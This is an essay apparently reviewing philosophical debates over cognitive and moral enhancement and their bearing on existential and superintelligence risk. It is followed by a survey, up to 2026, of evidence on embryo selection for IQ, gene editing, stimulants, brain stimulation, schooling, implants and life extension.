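Harris read Persson and Savulescu as saying that cognitive enhancement should wait until moral enhancement was ready. He objected that people would die every day during the wait from causes that smarter scientists might have dealt with. Many threats also have nothing to do with malice, including asteroids, new diseases and climate change.

Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, found a dilemma in the argument. Persson and Savulescu admitted that moral enhancement would require major scientific advances. Slowing science down would delay moral enhancement, but speeding it up would increase the danger that moral enhancement is meant to reduce.

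She also thought they had undervalued the benefits of science. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a little, and thought it would be "almost crazy" to enter. They considered the prize small because they assumed people already live well. Fenton replied that many people do not, and that someone whose crops keep failing could gain enormously from better science. She added that refusing the lottery is also risky. If only cleverer scientists and politicians can stop catastrophic climate change, humanity may lose everything by not enhancing them.

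Persson and Savulescu replied to Fenton that they give special weight to even very slight risks of a major catastrophe. That rule is reasonable for choosing between a gamble and a safe alternative, but it doesn't help much if both options carry some risk of catastrophe, as Fenton's climate example suggests, because the special weight then applies to both.

They replied to Harris that they had never recommended putting cognitive enhancement on hold, and that they had called progress worse in one respect, not overall. They argued that because moral enhancement was urgent, it would make no sense to hold back science that might produce it, and they asked why people could not pursue both kinds of enhancement. Their critics' misreading was partly understandable, because the 2008 paper also described the continued growth of scientific knowledge as bad for humanity. The later position is easier to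 defend but much milder. If cognitive enhancement may go ahead before moral enhancement exists, the position mostly amounts to advice to spend some of the research money on moral enhancement.

Harris asked, half seriously, whether he should sabotage his most talented students. This is a form of the reversal test, since if more intelligence would be dangerous, less might be safer. A good reply for Persson and Savulescu is that making people less intelligent would not get rid of existing weapons and would make accidents with them more likely.

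Gordon and Ragonese proposed a way out of Fenton's dilemma in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022). Regulators would at first allow new kinds of cognitive enhancement only for researchers working on moral enhancement. Once they succeeded, other people could have cognitive enhancement if they accepted moral enhancement first. The plan would work best for something like an implant, which a hospital can refuse to fit. A drug that improves concentration would be hard to confine to a few laboratories, and parents who select an embryo cannot know what work the child will choose. The plan also keeps a useful technology from everyone else until the research succeeds, and nobody knows how long that would take.

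### Could anyone make people kinder?

A small increase in average kindness might greatly reduce the danger. If the people willing to kill millions were those at the far low end of a bell curve of kindness, raising the average by a third of a standard deviation, the equivalent of 5 IQ points, would cut their number in the example from 820 to about 130. Harris objected that moral enhancement would only reduce the danger, whereas Persson and Savulescu wanted to eliminate it, but a reduction that large would be well worth having. However, the bell curve may not describe mass killers well, because some are insane and some believe that they are doing good.

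Persson and Savulescu claimed that women are in general more altruistic than men, and suggested using biomedical methods to make men more like women in empathy and aggression. But *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that stimulation is likely to improve only some of the capacities behind moral behaviour, and that it does not always have the desired effects. For example, people with more empathy may behave better towards their own group but retaliate more harshly against outsiders, which would not help prevent wars.

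Harris expected better results from education, public disapproval and law, which he credited with greatly reducing racism over the previous hundred years. He thought that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, so people who reason better should be less prejudiced. Persson and Savulescu replied that people often fail to do what they know is right, and that more knowledge will not cure a lack of motivation. False beliefs and lack of motivation both cause bad behaviour, and a treatment that only strengthened motivation could be dangerous if it made people act more firmly on false beliefs. When Harris returned to the dispute in *Moral Blindness* (2016), it still involved the difference between improving what people do and making them more motivated to be moral.

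Harris also feared that moral enhancement would threaten freedom. He quoted Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argued that there is no virtue in doing what one must. Persson and Savulescu answered that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now, and nobody thinks those people lack freedom. This is a good defence of voluntary treatment, but it does not justify compulsion, which is much harder to avoid if the aim is to stop mass murderers, who are the least likely to volunteer.

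By 2024 Persson and Savulescu were putting less emphasis on the malevolent few. Their paper *On the prospects of longtermism* accepts that people rarely do harm for its own sake. They worry more about ordinary people who favour themselves and those close to them, and who harm others by mistake or as a side effect. They still think moral enhancement is necessary, but add that humanity perhaps also needs cognitive enhancement, so that people can predict the consequences of their actions. If mistakes and side effects are the main danger, Harris and Fenton's case for smarter people is stronger.

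### Walker's three options

Mark Walker, who had proposed adjusting brain genes on the Extropians list in 2001, also started from the fear that more and more people would be able to destroy civilization, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Ship of Fools*, an essay of early 2009, he compared three courses:

- People could give up the dangerous knowledge and tools. Walker thought this would require draconian controls that nobody was likely to accept.
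- They could carry on as they were, with ever more people able to do ever more harm, especially through biotechnology.
- They could create posthumans, beings so much smarter, longer-lived and more virtuous than people that they would amount to a new genus.

Walker conceded that creating posthumans might be "a very dangerous social experiment", in a passage that the religious magazine First Things reprinted. But he thought not trying was even more dangerous, because a future with only humans would probably end in extinction. He reasoned that once people can destroy civilization, posthumans could hardly do much worse, and that the wisest posthumans would be the best leaders for a dangerous time.

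A critic in The New Atlantis replied that Walker came close to a tautology, because a project to make more virtuous beings will by definition make them if it works. The critic added that posthumans might replace human civilization instead of leading it to safety, and that people might not recognize posthuman virtue, just as a cat does not understand that its owner feeds it less for its own good. The critic also said Walker lacked imagination if he thought the capacity for evil had nearly reached its limit, because neuroscience may open up new kinds of pain and degradation. A reader commented below the article that the wisest and best people do not run the world today, and that Walker had not explained why they would if technology had made them.

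The last two points weaken Walker's argument the most. He needs posthumans to be only slightly more dangerous than people but much better at keeping everyone safe, although greater intelligence would presumably make them better at both causing harm and preventing it. He also has to assume that someone can engineer virtue. Persson and Savulescu wanted that just as much as he did, but they did not expect it soon.

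Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, agreed with Walker that enhancement was the safest available route. Verdoux accepted that it would make self-destruction more likely, but argued that the danger was rising anyway. Before 1945 there were one or two kinds of existential risk, such as an asteroid strike, whereas Bostrom had since listed 23. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction at 30% over five centuries, Bostrom put it at no less than 25%, and Rees gave civilization even odds of lasting the century. These estimates are a reason for concern, but they do not show that the danger is rising, because they are personal guesses about different periods. John F. Kennedy's estimate of the chance of all-out nuclear war in 1962, between a third and a half, was higher than Bostrom's. The longer list of risks does not show it either, because many remote dangers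 can together pose less risk than one serious danger.

Walker's comparison also leaves out the option of creating posthumans later. Suppose that humanity has a 1% risk of extinction each year, that creating posthumans would end that risk, and that doing so now has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If humanity never tried, it would have about a 13% chance of lasting 200 years, so on these numbers Walker is right that trying now is better than never trying. But if thirty years of research could cut the chance of disaster to 25%, waiting would give humanity a 55% chance of surviving both the thirty years and the change.

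People could not create posthumans immediately. If they have to start as embryos, the world carries on as it is while they grow up, so Walker's third course includes many of the dangers of his second.

### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls the two kinds of danger Walker was weighing "state risks" and "step risks". A state risk comes from being in a dangerous situation, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, the longer a soldier keeps his head above the parapet, the more chances a sniper has to shoot him. Humanity faces a state risk from asteroids, and another from nuclear weapons for as long as rival powers have them. A step risk comes from a single transition and ends when the transition is over. Going faster does not reliably reduce a step risk, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

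Building the first superintelligence is mainly a step risk, but a safe one could then reduce many state risks, as Bostrom had argued in 2003. Someone who worries most about state risks therefore has a reason to want superintelligence soon, while someone who worries most about the risk of building it has a reason to want more preparation first.

Smarter people would speed up both the development of superintelligence and the work of making it safe. Writers on AI strategy debated the net effect from 2011 onwards. If enhancement speeds up both equally, researchers will have done the same amount of safety work by the time superintelligence arrives, but in fewer years. The transition to superintelligence would then be no more dangerous than without enhancement, and the world would have spent less time exposed to state risks, which accumulate over time.

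Bostrom thought enhancement would probably help safety more than that. People can learn from crashes how to build safer aircraft, but they may not survive a first serious mistake with a superintelligence. So they have to make it safe largely through foresight and theory, which depend more on intelligence than on long experience.

Bostrom's argument is plausible, but some preparation takes time however clever people are. Governments need years to negotiate a treaty and to learn whether the other side keeps it. Much of today's AI safety research consists of experiments on existing models, so it depends on trial and error more than his argument implies. Smarter people also won't necessarily choose to work on safety. If companies pay them more to make AI powerful than to make it safe, enhancement could speed up AI capabilities more than safety research.

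### A worked example

The numbers here are invented to illustrate how the balance works. Suppose that without enhancement, superintelligence will arrive in 30 years and researchers do one unit of safety work a year. With no safety work, superintelligence would have a 60% chance of ending in disaster, and each unit lowers that chance by one percentage point. Each year until superintelligence arrives, there is also a 0.2% chance that something else destroys civilization. A safe superintelligence would remove that danger.

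Now suppose that enhancement makes AI research 25% faster, so that superintelligence arrives in 24 years, and makes safety research 50% faster. Researchers then complete 36 units of safety work instead of 30, despite having six fewer years. Humanity's chance of surviving rises from 66% to 72%.

The answer reverses if enhancement makes safety research only 10% faster and everything else stays the same. Researchers complete about 26 units, and the chance of surviving falls to 63%, lower than with no enhancement.

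| Case | Years until superintelligence | Units of safety work | Step risk | State risk per year | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 30 | 30 | 30% | 0.2% | 65.9% |
| Enhancement, safety work 50% faster | 24 | 36 | 24% | 0.2% | 72.4% |
| Enhancement, safety work 10% faster | 24 | 26.4 | 33.6% | 0.2% | 63.3% |
| No enhancement, more dangerous world | 30 | 30 | 30% | 1% | 51.8% |
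| Enhancement, safety work 10% faster, more dangerous world | 24 | 26.4 | 33.6% | 1% | 52.2% |

In the last two rows the state risk is five times higher, and enhancement again comes out slightly ahead even though it helps safety research very little, because avoiding six years in such a dangerous world is worth a somewhat riskier step. With the lower state risk, enhancement has to speed up safety research by about 22% to be worthwhile, nearly as much as it speeds up AI.

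Persson and Savulescu would object that enhancement also makes the waiting years more dangerous. In the favourable case, where safety research goes 50% faster, the yearly state risk would have to triple, from 0.2% to about 0.6%, to cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, a 5-point rise in everyone's IQ roughly tripled the number of capable attackers. But the yearly risk would probably rise less than that, because the number of capable defenders would triple too, and some of the risk comes from wars between states that already have the weapons.

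The example also assumes that enhancement works at once, as a drug might. Suppose instead that parents select embryos now and the children start research at 25. They would then affect only the last few years before superintelligence, which would arrive after 29 years instead of 30. Even if they sped up safety research by 50%, 31 units of safety work would be done by then, and humanity's chance of surviving would rise by only about one percentage point, from 66% to 67%.

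## 2014 to 2026: what has been achieved in making people smarter

In 2014 nobody could usefully rank embryos by their likely intelligence. Companies now legally sell such rankings in the United States. Choosing an embryo by the best scores should add a few IQ points on average. For people already born, schooling has the best evidence. Nobody has shown that a drug or device makes healthy adults much smarter for long.

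### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

Brothers and sisters inherit different mixtures of their parents' genes, so a couple's embryos would differ in intelligence even if they all grew up in the same conditions. A polygenic score picks up part of that difference. If the couple implant the embryo with the highest score instead of picking one at random, then

expected gain = (average best of *n* draws) × (spread of predicted IQ among siblings)

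The first term is the number of standard deviations by which the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The first few embryos help most, and a thousand give only about twice the gain of ten.

The second term depends on the score's accuracy. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so if a score has a correlation of *r* with IQ, the IQs it predicts for unrelated people have a standard deviation of 15 × *r*. Because siblings share parents, only about half of the variation in scores occurs within families, so the standard deviation among siblings is smaller by a factor of √2, which makes it about 10.6 × *r*.

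Geneticists usually report *r*², the share of the variation in IQ that the score accounts for. The gain is proportional to *r*, so doubling the gain requires a score that accounts for four times as much variation.

### Why the estimate fell from 11.5 points to 2.5

The best-known early figures come from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which simulated ten million couples and assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among siblings. According to a summary in *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), it found that picking the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points on average. The best of ten is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and 7.5 × 1.54 is also about 11.5. The same calculation gives 4.2 points for the better of two embryos, 18.8 for the best of a hundred and 24.3 for the best of a thousand.

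Five years later, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated a gain of about 3 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos, and 2.5 from the best of five, the typical number from one IVF cycle. The researchers used a real polygenic score, which accounted for 4.3% of the differences in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men, and combined the men's genomes on a computer to simulate the embryos that pairs of parents might produce. With *r*² at 4.3%, the spread in predicted IQ among siblings is only 2.2 points, and the formula gives 3.4 points for ten embryos and 2.6 for five.

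The two papers used the same kind of arithmetic and differed only in the predictor. A spread of 7.5 points requires a score that explains half the variation in IQ. No such score existed in 2014, and none exists now. Shulman and Bostrom were estimating what selection could do once geneticists had found most of the relevant variants, while Karavani and colleagues were estimating what a clinic could do in 2019. The 2016 summary forecast highly accurate prediction within five to ten years, which was too optimistic.

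Estimates of how good a score could become fall between these two figures. Branwen (2016), in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, assumed that common genetic variants account for about a third of the differences in test scores, which would allow a gain of 9 points from ten embryos. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, used studies that compare siblings to put the limit at 14%, which gave a gain of 6 points.

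These are all averages, and any one child may turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents who choose among ten embryos using a genetic score that accounts for 15% of the differences in IQ. Even if the score and the parents' abilities together captured everything heritable, the child's IQ would probably fall between 88 and 125, with an average of 106. About one in four such children would still have an IQ below 100. The researchers also studied 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families, although such scores predict height far better than IQ.

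### Testing scores on siblings

A genetic score can predict intelligence much better among strangers than among siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that early scores partly reflected whether people came from well-off ethnic groups or families, whose children did well for social reasons. A couple's embryos all share the same family background, so that part of the prediction doesn't help choose between them. The proper test is whether the sibling with the higher score tends to be cleverer.

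In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues ran this test on British twins from childhood to early adulthood and found that the scores lost much of their predictive power within families. A newer commercial score lost less when its developers tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings of European ancestry from UK Biobank, a large research database. Its correlation with a short reasoning test was 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 within families.

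That reasoning test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so its results are noisy. When the developers corrected for the noise, the correlation within families rose to 0.46. The correction is reasonable, because parents care about a child's real ability and not about luck on one short test. For five embryos, the formula gives 4.4 points without the correction and 5.6 with it. The developers have kept their algorithm secret, so nobody outside the company can confirm how accurate the score is.

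*Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) reports that in 2025 a scientist at Herasight, an American embryo-screening company, claimed gains of up to 9 IQ points. With a genetic score that accounts for a fifth of the differences in IQ, a couple would need about 20 embryos to expect a 9-point gain. Most couples would need several rounds of IVF to get that many.

### The claim of 14 points

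The largest claim so far comes from Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that released a set of models called Vitruvian in September 2026. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced that the intelligence model could "optimize" an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points, according to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026). The company scores embryos, up to about twenty per couple, and does not edit their genes.

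Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that the company's technical document describes a much more modest gain. The figure of 14.3 points is the expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, and for five embryos it is 10.8. A couple who don't use the test in effect pick an embryo at random, so the fair comparison is with an average embryo. The company puts that gain at about 7.2 points for ten embryos. For five it would be half of 10.8, or 5.4.

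In Nucleus's test on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry from UK Biobank, the model accounted for about 19% of the differences in cognitive ability. With that figure as *r*², the formula gives a spread of 4.6 points and a gain of 7.1 points for ten embryos, or 14.2 from lowest to highest. The company's arithmetic is therefore sound if the 19% is right.

That 19% is above Gusev's limit of 14%, but the two figures may both be right. His limit applies to test scores as measured. If about 40% of the variation in those scores was noise, as in the short UK Biobank test, the limit for real ability would be about 23%. So 19% is believable if it was corrected for noise, though surprisingly high otherwise.

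| Predictor | Share of IQ differences | Spread among siblings | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score used by Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Gusev's limit | 14% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| Branwen's limit | 33% | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

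The gains in the table are in IQ points over a random choice, and all of them come from the formula.

### What lowers the gain in practice

The computational biologist Lior Pachter objected that Nucleus's figure of 10.8 points assumes people do not choose partners of similar ability, an assumption he called false for cognitive traits. This matters because when people do choose such partners, more of the variation in scores occurs between families and less within them. The effect is probably moderate, though. If partners' scores had a correlation of 0.2, the spread among siblings would shrink by about a tenth, and the gain from five embryos would fall from 5.4 points to 4.8.

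Failed pregnancies matter more. If each transfer has a 60% chance of leading to a birth, and the couple work down the ranking until one succeeds, they will often end up with their second or third choice. The expected gain from five embryos then drops from 5.4 points to about 3.6.

Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, written by members of the 2019 team, lists other reasons to expect less. Older women produce fewer viable embryos. Parents who also want to select for health or height will get less of each, because the best embryo for one trait is seldom the best for the others. Scores also work much worse for people whose ancestors were not European. When the developers of the other commercial score tested it on American children, it kept about two thirds of its predictive strength among African Americans and three fifths among East Asian Americans. If Nucleus's model weakens as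 much, an African American couple with five embryos could expect about 3.6 points even if every transfer succeeded.

Parents may also select for something they don't want. Carmi Lab notes that genetic variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to a higher risk of anorexia and autism. But in newer evidence, American children with high scores on the other commercial predictor had, if anything, slightly fewer autistic traits. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told Michigan Public (2026) that parents could still unknowingly choose an embryo prone to a disease that the test misses. She said embryo scores were "not yet ready for prime time", particularly for IQ.

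There is not yet any direct evidence from children, because nobody has selected a group of embryos for intelligence, waited for the children to grow up and tested them. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. It recommended that Nucleus change its advertisements, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

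Even so, a couple of European ancestry who are going through IVF anyway and use one of the newest scores can probably give their child a real gain of 3 to 5 IQ points, and they may reasonably want it. The technique is much less useful to someone who hopes that smarter people will make AI safe. If 100,000 otherwise average children each gained 5 points, about 385 of them would have an IQ above 145, compared with about 135 children without the gain. The extra 250 would join about 11 million people who already score that high, and a child born in 2027 will not turn 25 until 2052.

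### Eggs and sperm made in the laboratory

The number of embryos is hard to increase because doctors can collect only a limited number of eggs from a woman. Researchers hope to overcome this limit by turning ordinary body cells into eggs or sperm. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes this as a priority for Herasight. With a score as good as Nucleus's, going from ten embryos to a hundred would, on its own, raise the expected gain only from 7.1 points to 11.6.

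It would matter much more if it allowed several rounds of selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman described this idea, called iterated embryo selection, in 2009, as *Iterated embryo selection* recounts. Shulman and Bostrom's version has four steps:

1. Test a number of embryos and choose those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less.
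3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes add up to something large.

If every round added as much as the first, five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add about 36 points with today's best score, and 57 with the score Shulman and Bostrom assumed. Fifteen rounds with today's score would reach the seven standard deviations above average that some advocates now aim for. The real gains would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the useful variation and separates the markers a score relies on from the variants that affect intelligence. Researchers also build the scores from people within the normal range, so nobody knows whether the predictions would hold far outside it.

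Shulman and Bostrom saw other drawbacks. Repeated crossing among a few families would cause inbreeding, so the project would need many donors or would have to use part of its selection to remove harmful variants. The children would also be less closely related to the people who raised them, which might put off most parents.

Researchers trying to make eggs and sperm from other cells have gone furthest in mice. In 2016 a Japanese team turned mouse skin cells into eggs in a dish, fertilized them and obtained healthy pups. Katsuhiko Hayashi's group announced in 2023 that it had made eggs from the cells of male mice, but only 7 of the 630 embryos it transferred became pups. In humans, scientists have turned stem cells into early precursors of eggs and sperm but have not grown them into mature eggs or sperm.

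A team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a different method in 2025. The team removed the nucleus from a donated egg, replaced it with the nucleus of a skin cell, and induced the egg to discard half of its chromosomes. About 9% of the 82 eggs the team made this way developed for roughly six days after fertilization, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method could help infertile couples, but it would not supply hundreds of embryos because it uses up one donated egg for each new one.

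Iterated selection therefore still lacks a safe way to turn human stem cells into mature eggs or sperm. Researchers would then have to show that embryos are healthy after many rounds of selection in the laboratory, which nobody appears to have done even in mice.

### Editing many variants at once

Germline editing can in principle add useful variants that neither parent has, so it does not depend on luck in the same way. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to protect them from HIV by copying a natural variant of a single gene, but the result did not match that variant. Later experiments on human embryos showed that cutting DNA with the same tool, CRISPR, can cause an embryo to lose part or all of a chromosome. Newer tools that change a DNA letter without cutting through both strands should reduce this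 danger.

In 2023 the American company eGenesis described healthy pigs that each carried 69 edits, designed to make their kidneys safer for human patients. The method would not carry over easily to editing people for intelligence. Fifty-nine of the edits disabled copies of the same viral sequence, so one set of molecular tools could find them all. The researchers also edited cells in a dish, picked out the ones that had changed correctly and cloned pigs from them. Cloning fails so often in mammals that using it to make children would be indefensible.

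Even with a perfect editing tool, geneticists would need to know which edits to make, the question Yudkowsky put to Walker in 2001. A polygenic score can use a marker that has no effect itself, as long as people usually inherit it with a variant that does. Editing only the marker would change nothing. Geneticists have found hundreds of places in the genome linked to intelligence, but for most of them they don't know which variant is responsible.

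If each correct edit added a fifth of a point (an invented figure), 200 correct edits would add 40 points. If geneticists had identified the right variant only half the time, the same 200 edits would add 20 points, and the child would bear the risk of 100 useless changes.

Diseases are an easier target for embryo editing than intelligence, because a few variants sometimes have large effects on disease risk, while intelligence depends on thousands of variants with much smaller effects. In 2025 the geneticist Peter Visscher, with Savulescu and two others, calculated that editing a fairly small number of variants could substantially reduce a person's risk of diseases such as Alzheimer's and diabetes. Editing mistakes would also pass to later generations, and D'Agostino writes in *Optimized Offspring* (2026) that the effects of embryo editing on the species are still unclear.

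### Drugs and brain stimulation

An effective drug could help people already working on AI safety, without waiting for children to grow up, but the effects found so far are small. In 2020 the psychologist Carl Roberts and colleagues combined placebo-controlled trials of three stimulants in healthy adults. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance on tests of memory, attention and similar abilities by 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil improved it by 0.12. They found no reliable benefit from amphetamine. On an IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points, but these were not IQ tests, and the effect wears off with the drug.

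Simple tests may also be a poor guide to difficult work. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults one of the same three drugs or a placebo, then set them puzzles in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent more time and made more moves but were no more likely to find the best answer, and the quality of their attempts fell. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to make good researchers better, although the drugs may still help someone short of sleep by keeping them awake.

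Brain stimulation has had mixed results. A 2015 review by Jared Horvath and colleagues found no reliable effect on thinking in healthy people from a single session of weak direct current through the scalp. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) had more success with alternating current in 150 people aged 65 to 88. After 20 minutes a day for four days, those who received the current remembered more words from a list than those given a sham treatment, and part of the benefit remained a month later. People with the poorest general cognitive performance at the start improved most. Using stimulation to slow memory loss in old age would be valuable, but helping older people remember word lists is a much smaller achievement than making a young scientist more intelligent.

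### Schooling

School is the most ordinary of these methods and has the best evidence behind it. Its effect is hard to measure because clever children tend to stay in school longer. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that dealt with this problem in different ways. Some took account of earlier test scores, some compared children on either side of the cut-off birthday for starting school, and some compared people schooled before and after a law kept pupils in school longer. Depending on the method, a year of schooling raised IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points.

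Norway's municipalities extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in the 1960s. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway used these differences in timing to estimate that each added year of schooling raised young men's IQs at about age 19 by 3.7 points.

One extra year of school may therefore raise measured IQ about as much as choosing among five embryos with the newest polygenic scores, and it works for children who already exist. The improvement may be narrower, though, because an earlier study by Ritchie and colleagues concluded that education raised scores on particular kinds of test question more than it raised general intelligence. More schooling can also do little for the people who matter most to the argument about AI, because they have usually had about twenty years of it already. It can do far more for the many children who leave school early.

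### Brain implants

Brain implants have made great progress since Vinge speculated about them in 1993, but the progress has been medical. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man who had almost lost the ability to speak because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. A computer turned his attempts to speak into words with about 97% accuracy, at around 32 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. In the same year Neuralink reported that its first patient, who is paralysed, could control a cursor at about 8 bits per second, less than a tenth of the speed of the slow link that Vinge thought would help stroke patients.

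These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury. Healthy people can already communicate with a computer faster than the devices allow, using their eyes, voice and fingers, and without brain surgery.

Implants that improve thinking itself are at a much earlier stage. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded from the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. When they stimulated it with patterns that had accompanied each patient's successful memories, the patients did about 35% better on a picture-memory task. The study had few patients. Most people with this kind of epilepsy already have memory problems, so it is unknown whether such a device would help someone with a good memory.

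### How the methods compare

In the table below, the waiting times for methods that begin with an embryo assume that people start to contribute at about 25.

| Method | Gain | Evidence | Years until the effect is felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 5 embryos | About 2.5 IQ points with the 2019 score; about 5 with the newest, before failed transfers | Formula and tests on siblings; no selected children tested as adults | About 25 |
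| Choosing the best of 10 embryos | About 3 points with the 2019 score; about 7 with the newest, before failed transfers | As above | About 25 |
| Repeated selection in the laboratory | Several standard deviations in theory | Laboratory-made eggs have produced mice; no mature human eggs from stem cells | Unknown, plus about 25 |
| Editing many variants | Unknown | Cloned pigs with 69 edits; nobody knows most of the variants to change for intelligence | Unknown, plus about 25 |
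| Stimulants | 0 to 0.2 standard deviations on simple tests, for some hours | Placebo-controlled trials; one trial found worse work on hard puzzles | None |
| Brain stimulation | Better recall of word lists in older people | A trial of 150 people; no reliable effect from single sessions of direct current | Less than 1 |
| An extra year of school | 1 to 5 IQ points, perhaps in particular skills | Studies of more than 600,000 people | 1, plus any school years left |
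| Brain implants | Restored communication for some patients; no gain shown in healthy people | Small studies of patients | Unknown for enhancement |

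## 2005 to 2026: what has been achieved in extending life and strength

People live somewhat longer than they did in 2005, when Bostrom published his fable about the dragon, but nobody has shown that any treatment slows human ageing. One drug, rapamycin, often makes mice live 10 to 25% longer, and researchers are testing it in people. The human trials so far have lasted weeks or months and measured things like body fat and blood proteins, so they can't show whether the drug makes people live longer.

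### The forecasts of the 2000s

*Modest and dramatic human life extension* (de Grey, 2006) compared the body to a machine that lasts as long as somebody maintains it. It argued that the body's chemistry steadily damages cells and molecules, and that the damage does little harm until middle age, when there is too much for the body to work around. De Grey proposed repairing the damage periodically and leaving the chemistry alone. His programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), listed seven kinds of damage, including lost cells, toxic old cells and mutations that lead to cancer, and a way to repair or get round each.

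De Grey gave a 50/50 chance of having the first treatments within about 25 years (by about 2031) if the early research soon got enough money. He expected them to halve each kind of damage. A middle-aged person would become biologically 15 to 20 years younger and then age about half as fast, so it would take 30 years to return to their biological age before treatment. By then researchers would have better treatments, and the person could have another round. De Grey called the rate of progress needed to keep people ahead of ageing in this way "longevity escape velocity". He thought people who stayed ahead would live more than 1,000 years on average.

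The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned a similar forecast into personal advice. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), he and the physician Terry Grossman told readers to use diet, exercise and supplements to survive until biotechnology could slow their ageing. That would keep them alive until nanotechnology could rebuild their bodies. Kurzweil was 56 and took about 250 pills a day. He is now 78 and expects escape velocity in the early 2030s. Exercise is worthwhile even if he is wrong, but no trial has shown that a pill regimen like his lengthens life.

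Many biologists expected much less. De Grey wrote in *Escape Velocity* (2004) that David Sinclair and other leading researchers thought medicine could lengthen human life by only a modest amount, such as 30%. Even that would add about 24 years. In 2005, 28 researchers objected that none of de Grey's proposed treatments had extended the life of any organism.

Earlier that year, the magazine Technology Review and de Grey's Methuselah Foundation had offered $20,000 to any biologist who could show that SENS was unworthy of learned debate. Nobody won, though the magazine paid one team for its "careful scholarship", according to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*. The team's leader, the geneticist Preston Estep, disputed the decision. Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, called SENS pseudoscience and said an untested plan was extremely difficult to prove wrong.

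Estep was right that failing to refute a plan is no reason to believe it will work. But "pseudoscience" was too harsh, because other scientists have since tested parts of the plan. In 2016 Mayo Clinic researchers removed senescent cells, the toxic old cells on de Grey's list, from genetically engineered mice, and the mice lived about a quarter longer. The idea has not yet worked as well in people. In 2020 Unity Biotechnology injected a drug meant to kill such cells into arthritic knees, and it relieved pain no better than a placebo.

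De Grey's dates were far too hopeful. He had hoped to have all seven repairs working in mice within about a decade, but nobody has managed that yet, partly because he never got the money he asked for. If his plan needed all seven, and each succeeded or failed independently, each would have needed about a 90% chance of success for the plan to have even odds. He also thought it "virtually certain" that better treatments would follow the first ones, and cited powered flight as a technology that kept improving, though airliners fly no faster now than they did in the 1960s.

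### Longer lives without slower ageing

After about age 30, a person's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. Better medicine and safer lives have lowered the risk at each age, but it still climbs steeply as people get older. If doctors could halve the risk for every adult, people would live nearly eight years longer, because each would have the risk of someone eight years younger. But they could still become frail at the same age. Slowing ageing would mean postponing frailty and most diseases of old age together. No one is confirmed to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

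Average lifespans are also rising more slowly. In rich countries, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, one of the more pessimistic studies, predicts that this pace will be 37 to 52% slower for people born between 1939 and 2000. Much of the earlier gain came from saving children, and few children in rich countries now die. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as expected, the old pace would not return.

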